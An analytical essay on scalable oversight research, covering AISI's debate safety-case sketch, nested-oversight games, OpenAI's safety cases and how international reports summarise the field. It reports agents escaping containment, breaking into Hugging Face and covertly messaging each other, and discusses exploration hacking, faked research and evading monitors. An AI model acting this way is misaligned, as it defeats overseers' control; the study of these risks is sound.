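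As in Kenton's tests, the debaters in these experiments had read something that the judge had not, and Buhl and colleagues observe that the gains had not carried over to experiments without that advantage. The engineer who has no time to read her refund code is a little like the judge who hasn't read the story, so debate may help her more than it would help a mathematician who has the whole proof in front of her but can't follow it.

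Research in 2026 has been more encouraging about human judges than about weaker models used in their place. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people as judges and more than 40 with language models as judges, using both single judges and panels. The debates were about ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expertise to assess. People judged better after debates, especially those who had been less confident. The weaker models showed no comparable gain in most settings and became less accurate in some. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result on a narrower question that is closer to how developers would use debate: whether it helps a weak judge decide which of a stronger model's answers to reward.

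The difference between people and models matters in practice because no company could pay people to judge every debate in a training run. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict human verdicts, and Buhl and colleagues also assume a simulated judge. A model trained to imitate human judges might do better than the untrained judges in the October experiments, but a developer would have to show that it does.

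Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated in 2025 how often a weaker system would successfully oversee a stronger one in four games, including debate and a hunt for hidden flaws in code. They set the gap at 400 Elo points, which in chess means that the stronger player scores about 91% of the available points. Oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in debate and less than 14% of the time in the other three games. These rates fell further as the supervised systems grew stronger.

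### Four claims about a research agent

The agent in AISI's sketch does AI research for the company that built it. Staff send it questions that would take a person 5 to 15 working days to answer. It runs for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and returns something like a research paper, after which the company resets the datacentre. A second copy discusses ideas with staff but cannot run code. Buhl and colleagues focus on the risk that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results. They propose training it by debate until it is honest, meaning that its answers are correct apart from a small, known share of errors. A developer would have to defend four claims.

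The first is that the agent has become good at debate, meaning that training has brought both debaters close to the equilibrium the theory describes. As evidence, a developer can show that scores have stopped rising. Theory adds only weak support, because it shows that equilibria are easy to compute in games small enough to write out in a table, which neural networks don't play. Scores might also level off because of exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying something, such as a certain counterargument, so that training cannot reward it. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to rule this out and call it a major gap. One of their ideas is to freeze one debater, Alice, and keep training the other, Bob, against her. If her reward hardly falls, she was probably not holding back. They suggest that exploration hacking is the main danger here, but they left the space for evidence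 blank and described the view as mostly a hunch.

The second claim, that an agent good at debate is mostly honest, relies on theory. Debate is needed because nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare it with an imaginary process, far too large to run, that would explore every argument and counterargument and ask a human judge about each branch. A developer must show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and that the process would give true ones. Prover-estimator debate is meant to establish the first point, provided that arguments in the agent's field are stable, which is another gap in the sketch.

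The second half is weaker. Random mistakes by judges should cancel out over many debates, but a bias that most judges share would not. Some good research decisions rest on experience that nobody can explain step by step. A debater might also use "safe" to mean "passes the tests" in one subclaim and "loses no money" in another, and prover-estimator debate cannot detect the switch. Developers could run trial debates in mathematics, where they know the right answers, though people who judge well there may judge badly elsewhere. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest things to get, and they list better protocols and studies of systematic human error among the open problems.

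The third claim is that the agent stays honest after deployment. The proposed method is to keep training it. Every answer and action goes through a debate, and the developer retrains the agent at short intervals so that it faces the same pressure as before. The evidence would be fairly ordinary records showing that retraining happens often enough and reaches every copy. But retraining corrects an agent only after it has gone wrong. Where a single action could do irreparable damage, the developer would need assurance beyond the agent's good behavior in training. How to get that assurance remains an open problem.

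The fourth claim is that the setting can tolerate the errors that remain. Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent uses each error as harmfully as it can. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and at most one in 1,000 is bad, so a run contains at most one bad action on average. If faking a research paper convincingly took twenty bad actions, sabotage would be practically impossible. If it took only two, and bad actions occurred at random, up to about one run in four would contain enough. Experts have to estimate the required number by imagining how sabotage would work. The sketch makes this argument only for false research papers, and malicious code and escape from the datacentre would need separate arguments.

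The arithmetic also assumes that the agent cannot escape the datacentre or coordinate with its other runs. Events at OpenAI in 2026 make that harder to take for granted. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, an internal research model got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. Agents meant to be isolated from one another used a shared software service as a message board, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). On 20 September another agent sent questions to an outside chatbot through a misconfigured address service. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job. Neither environment was the offline datacentre of the sketch, but a developer making the fourth claim would now have to explain why its own barriers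 were better.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques" and that developers need much better ones before they can rely on it.

### What an official could do with the sketch

An official who asks whether debate works will get different answers from different researchers. The sketch breaks that question into several smaller ones that different people can investigate.

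| Claim | What an official could ask to see | Who could assess it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is good at debate | Training scores, and what happened when a new opponent trained against it | Machine-learning engineers |
| Skill at debate implies honesty | The proof with its assumptions, and trial debates on questions with known answers | Complexity theorists and psychologists |
| It stays honest in use | Records of how often the company retrains the agent, and whether updates reach every copy | Auditors |
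| The setting tolerates some errors | An estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take, and tests of the datacentre's isolation | Security specialists |

The argument as a whole is weaker than any of its four claims. Someone who is 90% confident in each claim, and thinks the claims are independent, should be only 66% confident that the agent is safe. Buhl and colleagues suggest combining the debate argument with others that could fail for different reasons, such as one based on tests of how the agent behaves when it believes nobody is watching.

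A structured argument also helps when a result turns out to be wrong. When AISI published the sketch, the paper on prover-estimator debate had not yet come out, and Buhl and colleagues wrote only that they believed the protocol would avoid obfuscated arguments. An early version of that paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who became co-authors, found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 revision has the new definition. An official with the sketch could have traced the error to the parts of the first two claims that need a proof, and seen that the third and fourth had separate evidence. A two-line summary saying that a new protocol solves obfuscation would not have shown her what the error affected.

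Specialists in older safety-critical industries have a more basic objection to how AI researchers, including AISI's, use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that these researchers have adopted the term but much less of the practice. Engineers in the older industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while AI researchers have tended to write one to justify a system that is already built. The debate sketch is less open to this criticism than most because it starts with the choice of training method and continues into use. Still, an offshore engineer would probably have started with the hazards. The sketch discusses them in detail only under its fourth claim, and then examines just one of three.

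As far as is known, no developer has submitted a safety case based on debate to any authority. The sketch has so far had more influence on research. Buhl and colleagues based the alignment section of AISI's research agenda on its gaps, which helps explain why debate was so prominent in the Alignment Project's call for proposals.

### Debate and safety cases at OpenAI

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues wrote that they knew of no documented use of scalable oversight protocols in production. OpenAI had just begun to publish its own approach to safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, and debate would be one form of it. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI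 calls an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that it can't yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody designed.

The documentation has to cover training for alignment, containment and live monitoring, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. A second team member then writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist, review the result, and any of them can veto the training run. The process resembles a debate with people in every role, where one side defends a claim, another attacks it, and the judge knows less about the details than either. OpenAI may not have taken the idea from debate research, since organisations have appointed devil's advocates for centuries.

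By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review each time a model moved from research to staff use and from there to the public. 日本時事新聞 describes four layers of protection: alignment, containment, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. Neither debate nor weak-to-strong generalisation is among the measures it describes. During research OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Buhl and colleagues had reached much the same view eighteen months earlier.

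These accounts support what Bodkin and colleagues say about debate, at least at OpenAI, but they also describe AI-assisted oversight in daily use. OpenAI assesses during training and before release how easy a model is to monitor, including whether it writes down an intention to cheat, and it monitors all staff use of its frontier models. It also has AI agents look for flawed training tasks that a model could exploit, and a tool called Auto-Review sends risky coding actions back to the employee. According to Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, automatic reviews guard much of the company's development process and people step in only in exceptional cases. But neither 日本時事新聞 nor 卜 gives an error rate for OpenAI's AI reviewers, and without one nobody could use them to support the second claim of AISI's sketch.

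OpenAI's practice doesn't show what other companies do. Google DeepMind employs two of the theorists behind prover-estimator debate and committed in 2025 to producing safety cases, so it would be a natural place for a first trial. It has not publicly reported running one on a product.

The safety case has spread further than debate, and AISI may have contributed to that. Jasmine Wang led a team at AISI before returning in 2025 to OpenAI, where she co-led its safety cases programme. She gives this history in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter she wrote with Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni after the company dismissed all three in the autumn of 2026. Her move is evidence of a connection, but safety cases were already common in other industries, and OpenAI could have adopted them without AISI. The new procedure gives the power to veto a training run to OpenAI's own executives.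 The company's guidelines also open the cases to its internal oversight bodies and to auditors, but according to the letter they give no government body a say.

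## How the International AI Safety Report summarises oversight research

Officials are more likely to learn about oversight research from the International AI Safety Report (the Report) than from AISI's debate sketch.

Five instalments of the International AI Safety Report had appeared by February 2026. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) came out in May 2024 and described research on general-purpose AI as "not yet settled science". Bengio (2025) published the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report*, in January 2025, with contributions from 96 experts. Two shorter "key updates" followed that autumn. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) covered capabilities and risks in October, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) covered safeguards and risk management in November. Bengio and colleagues published the second full edition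 in February 2026. It has 156 pages before the references, compared with 229 in the first, partly because it covers fewer kinds of risk.

### How a paper gets in

The debate sketch took nine months to get from AISI's researchers into the 2026 edition. More than 30 writers draft the text and choose what to cite, led by Bengio, two lead writers and three chapter leads. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The writers then send the combined draft to an advisory panel of nominees from countries and international organisations, to senior advisers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and to reviewers from industry and civil society. The industry reviewers in 2026 came from 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

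The writers decide which of these reviewers' comments to accept, and the panel gives only technical feedback. An OpenAI employee or a government's nominee could argue against a sentence about oversight but could not remove it. The writers have chosen not to make policy recommendations.

Bengio and colleagues, in describing their process, give a cut-off date of December 2025 but no quality standard for including papers. The Alignment Project, by contrast, told applicants how reviewers would judge them. Bengio and colleagues cite ten papers when discussing scalable oversight, eight of them listed as preprints. Citing preprints lets new work reach governments quickly, but it also means that officials depend heavily on the writers' judgement about which ones are sound.

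### What the asterisks mean

An asterisk marks references with ties to the AI industry. In the 2026 edition, it means that a for-profit AI company published the paper or that more than half of its authors work for such companies. The November 2025 update set the threshold at half or more and applied the authorship test only to preprints. A preprint with two company authors out of four would therefore have had an asterisk in the update but not in the 2026 edition.

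The marks matter for oversight research because companies produce so much of it. Nine of the ten oversight papers are in the section on technical safeguards, and five of the nine have asterisks. At least two of these nine papers seem to be marked wrongly. The 2023 debate experiment by Julian Michael and colleagues has an asterisk, although most of its authors worked at New York University. The 2024 experiment by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind has none. The writers may have left it unmarked because they carried over the November rule about preprints, since they list the paper under the conference that accepted it, but that rule wouldn't explain the asterisk on Michael's paper.

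The report's asterisk marks papers from industry, but it doesn't show whether a result favours the company behind it. Kenton and colleagues, for example, reported mixed results for debate, a method their own employer was developing. An official who discounted every industry paper would lose some of the evidence both for and against debate.

### Comparison with the UN climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, also avoids telling governments which policies to adopt. Unlike the Report, however, the IPCC holds a session where government delegates go through its summary for policymakers line by line until they all agree. The scientists who draft the summary attend and can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying chapters. Governments accept those chapters as a whole, without rewriting them.

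Leaving out government approval saves time. The IPCC stopped admitting new papers to the physical science volume of its latest assessment at the end of January 2021, and governments approved the summary that August. Writing on the International AI Safety Report ended on 5 December 2024, and that edition came out in January. The IPCC took longer partly because its volume was larger, with 234 authors. Even so, another six months would have left an AI report badly out of date. In the few weeks before the Report was published, OpenAI announced test results for its model o3, and Bengio had to add a note about them. He admitted that until recently he had thought one of the tests, on abstract reasoning, was out of reach.

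Bengio and colleagues can also be blunter because they don't need governments to approve their text. In 2014, governments approving the IPCC's summary on cutting emissions removed figures that grouped countries by income, though the figures stayed in the full report. Bengio and colleagues were free to write that AI companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly, and to report the argument that developers' incentives fit poorly with thorough risk assessment. A government with large AI companies to protect might have opposed both statements.

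The IPCC gains political weight in return, because a government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dispute later. Approval doesn't guarantee support. At the 2018 climate talks, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would not agree to "welcome" the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming. By contrast, no government has had to agree to anything in the International AI Safety Report. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition, but its disclaimer states that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

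American involvement has also shrunk. In January 2025 the advisory panel had a member from the US Department of Commerce. The 2026 edition lists nominees from 29 countries, including China but not the United States, and from the European Union, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the United Nations. An unwilling American government could have held up the summary under the IPCC's procedure. It had no such power over the Report, but the findings may now have less influence in the country where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based.

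### Fifty-nine words on ten papers

The 2026 edition mentions scalable oversight in two passages, one on loss of control and the other on technical safeguards. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The November 2025 update also touches on oversight research when it discusses human feedback, but does not name the field.

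| Place | What readers learn about oversight | Length | Papers cited | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 update, human feedback | Researchers give evaluators tools to find and correct a model's errors | One sentence of 30 words | 2 | Effectiveness varies with setting and use |
| 2026 edition, loss of control | "Scalable oversight" means AI systems overseeing other AI systems | 15 words | 1 | None |
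| 2026 edition, technical safeguards | Researchers are developing AI assistance for people who evaluate complex tasks | Two sentences, 44 words | 9 | "limited reliability"; extent of use in training not publicly known |
| 2026 edition, table of 17 safeguards | No row for scalable oversight, debate or weak-to-strong generalisation | None | None | None |
| 2026 edition, glossary | No entry for any of the three terms | None | None | None |

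The two passages in the 2026 edition, which has more than 1,300 references, cover ten papers in 59 words, or about six words per paper. Neither passage mentions debate or weak-to-strong generalisation. The glossary defines "safety case", "human in the loop" and capture-the-flag exercises, a kind of cybersecurity training.

The report discusses scalable oversight in two passages, but a reader could easily miss that they concern the same field. The passage on loss of control uses the term and describes AI systems overseeing each other, with no people involved. The one on safeguards describes people judging difficult work with AI help, without using the term. A reader who relied on the first passage would probably count a company's automatic code reviewer as scalable oversight and leave out an experiment in which human judges listened to a debate.

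The nine papers in the safeguards passage include the experiments by Michael, Kenton and Khan, AISI's debate sketch, and a study of AI critics that look for bugs in code, which is close to what the engineer with 14,000 unread lines needs. They also include a paper by Yilun Du and colleagues on "multiagent debate", a different method in which several copies of a model discuss a question to improve their answer, and no weaker judge has to decide who is right. None of the ten papers sets out the complexity theory behind debate, and none is about weak-to-strong generalisation. Both passages therefore omit the theoretical work that AISI hoped to attract through the Alignment Project.

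"Limited reliability" is a fair description of the experiments. Khan's human judges were still wrong 12% of the time after a debate, and Buhl and colleagues thought their own safety argument weak with current techniques. The report's short treatment of oversight research is easier to defend as a description of current practice than as a guide to what governments may need later. It gives more space to filters and watermarks, which companies already use, whereas nobody had documented a company using debate in production. But the 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, some of which have not yet materialised, and oversight research is largely preparation for those.

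### What one paper became

In its passage on loss of control, the 2026 edition cites only one paper for scalable oversight, a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues that measured how often oversight fails in four games. The report cites the study for a definition: "one set of AI systems is used to oversee other AI systems". It omits the games, the 400-point gap in Elo, and the success rates of about 52% in debate and less than 14% in the other games. The definition appears in a list of methods that, according to Bengio and colleagues, researchers are "advancing" to catch misalignment early, so the study serves as evidence that people are working on oversight.

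Lack of space doesn't fully explain this, because the writers kept more detail elsewhere. In the November update, Bengio and colleagues report that attackers can get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts, which gives readers both the failure rate and the condition under which it holds. A sentence on Engels could have done the same: "In one study, debate allowed a weaker system to oversee a much stronger one successfully about half the time." An official who read that would know to ask a developer how large the gap was between its overseer and the system being overseen.

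The update shortens another paper just as severely. The paper, whose title begins "Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI", proposes that critics review each other's criticisms. The update covers it in the 30-word sentence about evaluators' tools, together with a test of how well models repair code after feedback. Readers can't tell from that sentence that one of the two is about supervising systems more capable than people.

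The debate sketch has the opposite problem. The report conveys its subject but not that it is a safety case, listing it among methods for helping people evaluate AI output. Where the 2026 edition discusses safety cases for loss of control, it cites only the AI control sketch by Korbak and colleagues. An official looking there for an argument that a model is honest would not find AISI's attempt at one, or its list of missing evidence.

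### What officials learn instead

Bengio and colleagues explain the problem that oversight research tries to solve much more fully than they explain the research. In one of their examples, a chatbot is asked whether a 75-year-old woman with high blood pressure, an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and a history of falls should take warfarin, a blood thinner. Her irregular heartbeat puts her at risk of a stroke, but the drug could cause internal bleeding. Even an experienced doctor would need time to decide whether the chatbot's answer was right. They also cite an experiment in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often.

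The International AI Safety Report plainly describes the limits of human oversight. People tend to trust automated systems too readily (automation bias), and some decisions come too fast or in too great a number for anyone to review. Officials who read the report will understand why having a human check decisions is not enough, but they will learn much less about what might work better.

The 2026 edition is organised around the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

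The example of debate shows how a government could act too early or wait too long. Suppose a government had decided in February 2026 that developers must train their models by debate, with weaker models as judges. By October, five experiments had found that weaker models mostly did not judge better after a debate, although human judges did. Companies would have spent heavily to comply with a rule that achieved little. A more cautious government might wait for solid proof that a method works, but meanwhile AI agents would be doing research that nobody had properly checked.

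This framing of the choice leaves out rules that would produce the missing evidence. For example, a government could require developers to publish the error rates of their AI reviewers without requiring any particular method of review. Bengio and colleagues come close to this idea but don't propose such a rule, because they make no recommendations. They write that policymakers have little information about how developers test and monitor their systems, and that researchers have discussed transparency and incident reporting as possible remedies.

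The International AI Safety Report sets out "evidence gaps" and "challenges for policymakers" in separate passages for each subject. On loss of control, one gap is how likely a model must be to undermine human control before mitigation should become mandatory, a threshold that the report says remains difficult to assess. The challenges for policymakers include how to support better evaluation and mitigation methods, and whether to make rules about what AI systems may access and do.

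The last point, about the setting in which a company uses an AI system, is the easiest to turn into a rule. The International AI Safety Report describes three features of that setting: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. A regulator could apply these to the shop's coding agent without knowing any oversight research, perhaps by forbidding it to change live payment code until a person approves. The rule would be clear and enforceable, but the person would still have to approve 14,000 lines, a difficulty that the 59 words barely describe.

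### Objections to the Report

Readers concerned mainly with AI's present effects could object to the Report's focus on frontier systems. The first edition had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and colleagues left these out of the second edition when they narrowed its scope after what they call extensive consultation. In his foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness, and he called for fair access to computing power and data. A government with those priorities will find less in the second edition than in the first.

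The writers reply that a shared assessment is most useful where scientists understand least, and that other bodies cover the rest. They name in particular the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025 with 40 members and a mandate to summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects each year. Its summaries must be relevant to policy but not prescriptive, so they are no more likely than the Report to specify which oversight method a regulator should require. But the panel has a mandate from the whole UN, whereas the Report began with the 30 or so countries at Bletchley Park.

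The International AI Safety Report's narrower scope freed space for the systems that people will find hardest to supervise. That should have helped its coverage of oversight research, but the report devotes little of that space to methods for supervising these systems.

A more practical complaint is that the report gives no advice. An official drafting a rule on AI oversight needs to know which methods are good enough. From the phrase "limited reliability", the official can conclude that no method should be relied on alone, but not what to do instead. Bengio and colleagues argue that leaving out advice lets governments act on their own values while sharing the same scientific basis.

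The writers decline to recommend policies, but they do judge some methods. They conclude that several layers of safeguards offer stronger protection than any single one, and use this as a heading in their summary. The November update adds the qualification that attackers have broken through multiple layers by designing an attack for each. The writers could treat debate the same way, stating where it has helped judges and where it has not, without telling any government to require it.

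Each edition also dates quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control, but that researchers had seen early forms of the relevant behaviour in the laboratory. Five months later, an OpenAI research model broke into Hugging Face's systems. This fell well short of loss of control as they define it, but it meant the evidence no longer came only from the laboratory.

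The International AI Safety Report's statements on oversight have also become dated. The report said that the public did not know how far companies used AI-assisted evaluation to train their most advanced models, but OpenAI has since described some of its own monitoring and review. The October experiments also make it harder to defend a single verdict on AI-assisted judging, because the results depended heavily on who was judging.

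The International AI Safety Report addresses this problem by publishing key updates. Two came out within ten months of the first edition, which the IPCC's approval process would hardly have allowed. An update could report the October experiments in a single sentence.

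## How the Singapore Consensus ranks oversight research for policymakers

The organisers of the Singapore Consensus wanted to complement the International AI Safety Report with an agenda of technical problems that researchers from rival countries and companies agree are worth working on. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) wrote the first version, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, around a conference on 26 April 2025. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) revised it after a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026 and published the result, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, in July.

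More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the revision. They include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei. The list also includes staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and the EU's AI Office, but nobody from the US centre. Everyone contributed as an individual, so the list doesn't commit any company or government to anything.

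### A draft that a hundred people could accept

In 2025 a planning committee of eight collected research proposals from the Report and from existing agendas, including those of AISI, NIST, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The committee sent a consultation draft to everyone attending the conference, then revised it several times in response to comments, looking for points of broad agreement. A steering committee of 14, including Bengio, followed much the same process for the 2026 revision. Neither version describes a vote or a rule for settling disputes.

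This kind of drafting makes it easier to add a topic than to remove one. Debate protocols, for example, can go on the list if the other participants merely tolerate them, but removing them requires persuading their supporters. Comparisons between fields are even harder to agree on, because each one ranks somebody's work lower. The 2026 main report therefore has no numbered order of priorities, sums of money or deadlines. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues were encouraged by how far contributors agreed on the priorities, but they acknowledge that not everyone agrees on how to rank them.

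Any ranking of topics in the Singapore Consensus comes mostly from where they appear. Some are in the executive summary or the pages written for policymakers, and others are only in the technical chapters. Scalable oversight appears by name only in the technical chapters.

### The entry on scalable oversight

The Singapore Consensus gives the subject about 160 words, nearly three times as many as the Report's 2026 edition. It defines the subject as less capable systems overseeing and controlling more capable ones. It mentions two common approaches, debate and giving the weaker overseer more computing power, and adds that these might not scale to superhuman systems.

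A summary above the entry gives one advantage of the techniques, which is that they "can be incorporated" into developers' safety cases. The entry cites AISI's debate sketch only as an example of debate and omits the sketch's conclusion that the argument is not strong with current techniques. An official could easily take "can be incorporated" to mean that somebody has a working version.

The same summary warns that scalable oversight is "not uniquely useful for safety" and may increase risk if developers use it to build capabilities that people cannot reliably monitor. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues connect this to "safetywashing", or justifying research as safety work when it has no net safety benefit. If debate gave a company a reliable score for code that no engineer has time to read, the company could use the score to catch bugs, such as a function that refunds a customer twice.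 It could also use the score to train its coding agent, which could end up writing code that is even harder to follow.

A supporter of debate might answer that companies will build stronger agents anyway, and that training them on unreliable scores would be worse. The disagreement depends on whether the lack of a trustworthy score is now holding companies back, and the Consensus offers no evidence on that.

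The warning may also explain why the 2026 text does not label scalable oversight an "area of mutual interest". The label marks topics where competitors lose little by sharing the work, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. Incident reporting has the label, as do filters that keep bioweapon protocols out of training data. The omission is weak evidence, because the writers say that they have not marked every case, but a company might well prefer not to share a method that helps train better models.

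The entry identifies one "core research gap" among the open problems: nobody has verified that the AI systems doing the overseeing are aligned, although developers increasingly use them to supervise internal research. Researchers also need oversight that stays reliable when people make systematic errors, which was one of the weakest points in the debate sketch. The entry also calls for better debate protocols and for ways to combine people with relatively trusted weaker models to monitor stronger ones. It proposes estimating how likely several safeguards are to succeed together, and gives a study of nested oversight as the example.

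### Nested oversight in four games

In nested oversight, a trusted weak model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a still stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how often this process would succeed. They point out that American regulators expect aircraft to have fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours, while assurances about nested oversight had been only qualitative.

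"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" tested 14 language models in four games, in which a "Houdini" tries to defeat oversight and a "Guard" tries to stop it. One model was left out of some games.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers work out by discussion which other player is secretly killing them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge who cannot see the source text picks the right answer after three rounds | 51.7% |
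| Backdoor Code | An inspector spots a fault hidden in a program that still passes its tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping a fictional company, with a third model as narrator and referee | 9.4% |

The gap is one of general ability, which Engels and colleagues took from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. They also gave every model separate ratings for each game, one as Guard (G) and one as Houdini (H), and plotted how these rise with general ability. The chance that a Guard wins is then

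1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Nested oversight works only if every step succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. Breaking a large ability gap into smaller ones makes each step more likely to succeed but adds more steps that can fail. Suppose a game favours neither side when the players have equal general ability, and ratings in the game rise point for point with ability. One step of 400 points then succeeds 9% of the time, and two steps of 200 succeed only 6% of the time. If the game instead gives the overseer a 400-point advantage at equal ability, one step succeeds 50% of the time and two steps 58%. Nesting therefore helps when the overseer starts with an advantage, and the practical task is to find forms of oversight that provide one.

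The 51.7% estimate for Debate is barely better than guessing, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. It is still by far the highest estimate among the four games, but random play almost never wins the other three, so a summary that gave officials only the Debate figure would mislead them.

All four estimates also go beyond the data. The strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart, with Arena ratings of 1377 and 1103, so Engels and colleagues had to extend their fitted lines to reach a gap of 400. In the code game, even the strongest attackers did not do much better than 50% against the weakest inspectors, so the 10% estimate depends on the trend continuing.

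The trends may be more useful than the percentages. In debate, judges improved as their general ability rose, but debaters did not become more persuasive as theirs did, which is encouraging. In the code game, attackers gained more from ability than inspectors did, though stronger attackers wrote more backdoors that worked, not subtler ones. That game is the closest match to the engineer's 14,000 lines, but its programs were short and their faults were often obvious to a person. The models also misbehaved only because the researchers told them to. The calculation assumes that a failure at one link doesn't make failure at the next more likely.

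The Consensus cites the study as an example of what researchers could try to measure, which is fair for a first attempt, but gives none of its numbers. Three of the study's four authors contributed to the 2025 Consensus, and one of them, Max Tegmark of MIT, sat on the planning committee and helped coordinate the writing. The team had finished most of its experiments only six days before the conference. A group with nobody at the conference would probably have found it harder to get such a new paper onto the list. Song and colleagues cited the work twice and called the general approach "promising". The 2026 version cites it once and leaves out the word "promising".

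### How the wording changes for officials

The 2026 version has new pages for policymakers, headed "Research Priorities by Policy Area". They sort the research into seven areas, including cyber misuse, child safety and open-weight models. The last area is "Loss of control and oversight of automated frontier AI development". Its priorities include "verifying that AI systems used to supervise other AI are themselves trustworthy", keeping models' written reasoning honest and readable, and using AI systems that do not act on their own as guardrails for agents.

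| Point about oversight | 2025 entry | 2026 entry | 2026 policy page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | An approach and an open problem | The same | Absent |
| Might not scale to superhuman systems | Stated | Stated | Absent |
| The overseer may be untrustworthy | Not raised; refers to "trusted weaker systems" | "Core research gap" | The whole item |
| May raise capabilities beyond what people can monitor | Absent | A prominent warning | Absent |
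| Measuring the reliability of nested oversight | "Promising" | Listed | Absent |

The policy page turns a research field into a question an official could ask a company: how do you know your AI reviewer isn't missing faults, or hiding them? The question is clearer than anything in the technical entry, and it concerns something companies already do. Unlike the Report's passage on loss of control, the page also treats the overseer as something people have to check.

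But checking an overseer is only part of the research. The policy page does not mention debate or say that it might fail for superhuman systems. It also omits the warning about capabilities, which matters to officials deciding what to fund. The page gives a section number for each item, so a careful reader could find all of this in the main report.

The revision also removed material from the technical chapters. In 2025, the part on controlling very powerful systems had separate entries on containment, corrigibility (designing systems that let people correct them or shut them down), and "human-centric oversight". The oversight entry relied on Ashby's Law, a principle from cybernetics that a controller must be at least as complex as whatever it controls. People's speed, expertise and attention therefore limit what they can control, even with AI assistance. The engineer's difficulty with her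 refund code is an example of this limit. The 2026 version drops the oversight entry and states that human involvement is essential, but doesn't explain how much people can manage.

The main report does not mention weak-to-strong generalisation. Song and colleagues listed it among the control chapter's priorities in 2025, but the chapter contained no entry on it.

The 2026 version has a companion report on managing AI agents, which sets out ten principles. The tenth is human oversight. The report draws on what developers already do and on rules in the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union, so it is closer to guidance than to a list of research topics.

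### Looking for effects on money and policy

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues hope the Consensus will inform research funding and support policy development. Officials at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority made similar claims for the first version (2025) in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's AI website. They called that version a research roadmap and a common language that would help countries coordinate research and regulation. They named no grant programme or budget that followed from it, and the 2026 version doesn't report any funding that resulted from it.

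The Consensus has been more visible as a diplomatic achievement. At a panel in February 2026, Lee Tiedrich, an adviser to the Report, cited it as evidence that Singapore was at the forefront of AI governance. She then asked the country's digital minister, Josephine Teo, how to turn the science into tools that people could use, according to *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). Teo has said that building trust involves practical guidelines, updated laws and technical standards, GovInsider reported in *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era*. A list of research priorities can inform these guidelines, laws and standards, but somebody still has to write them.

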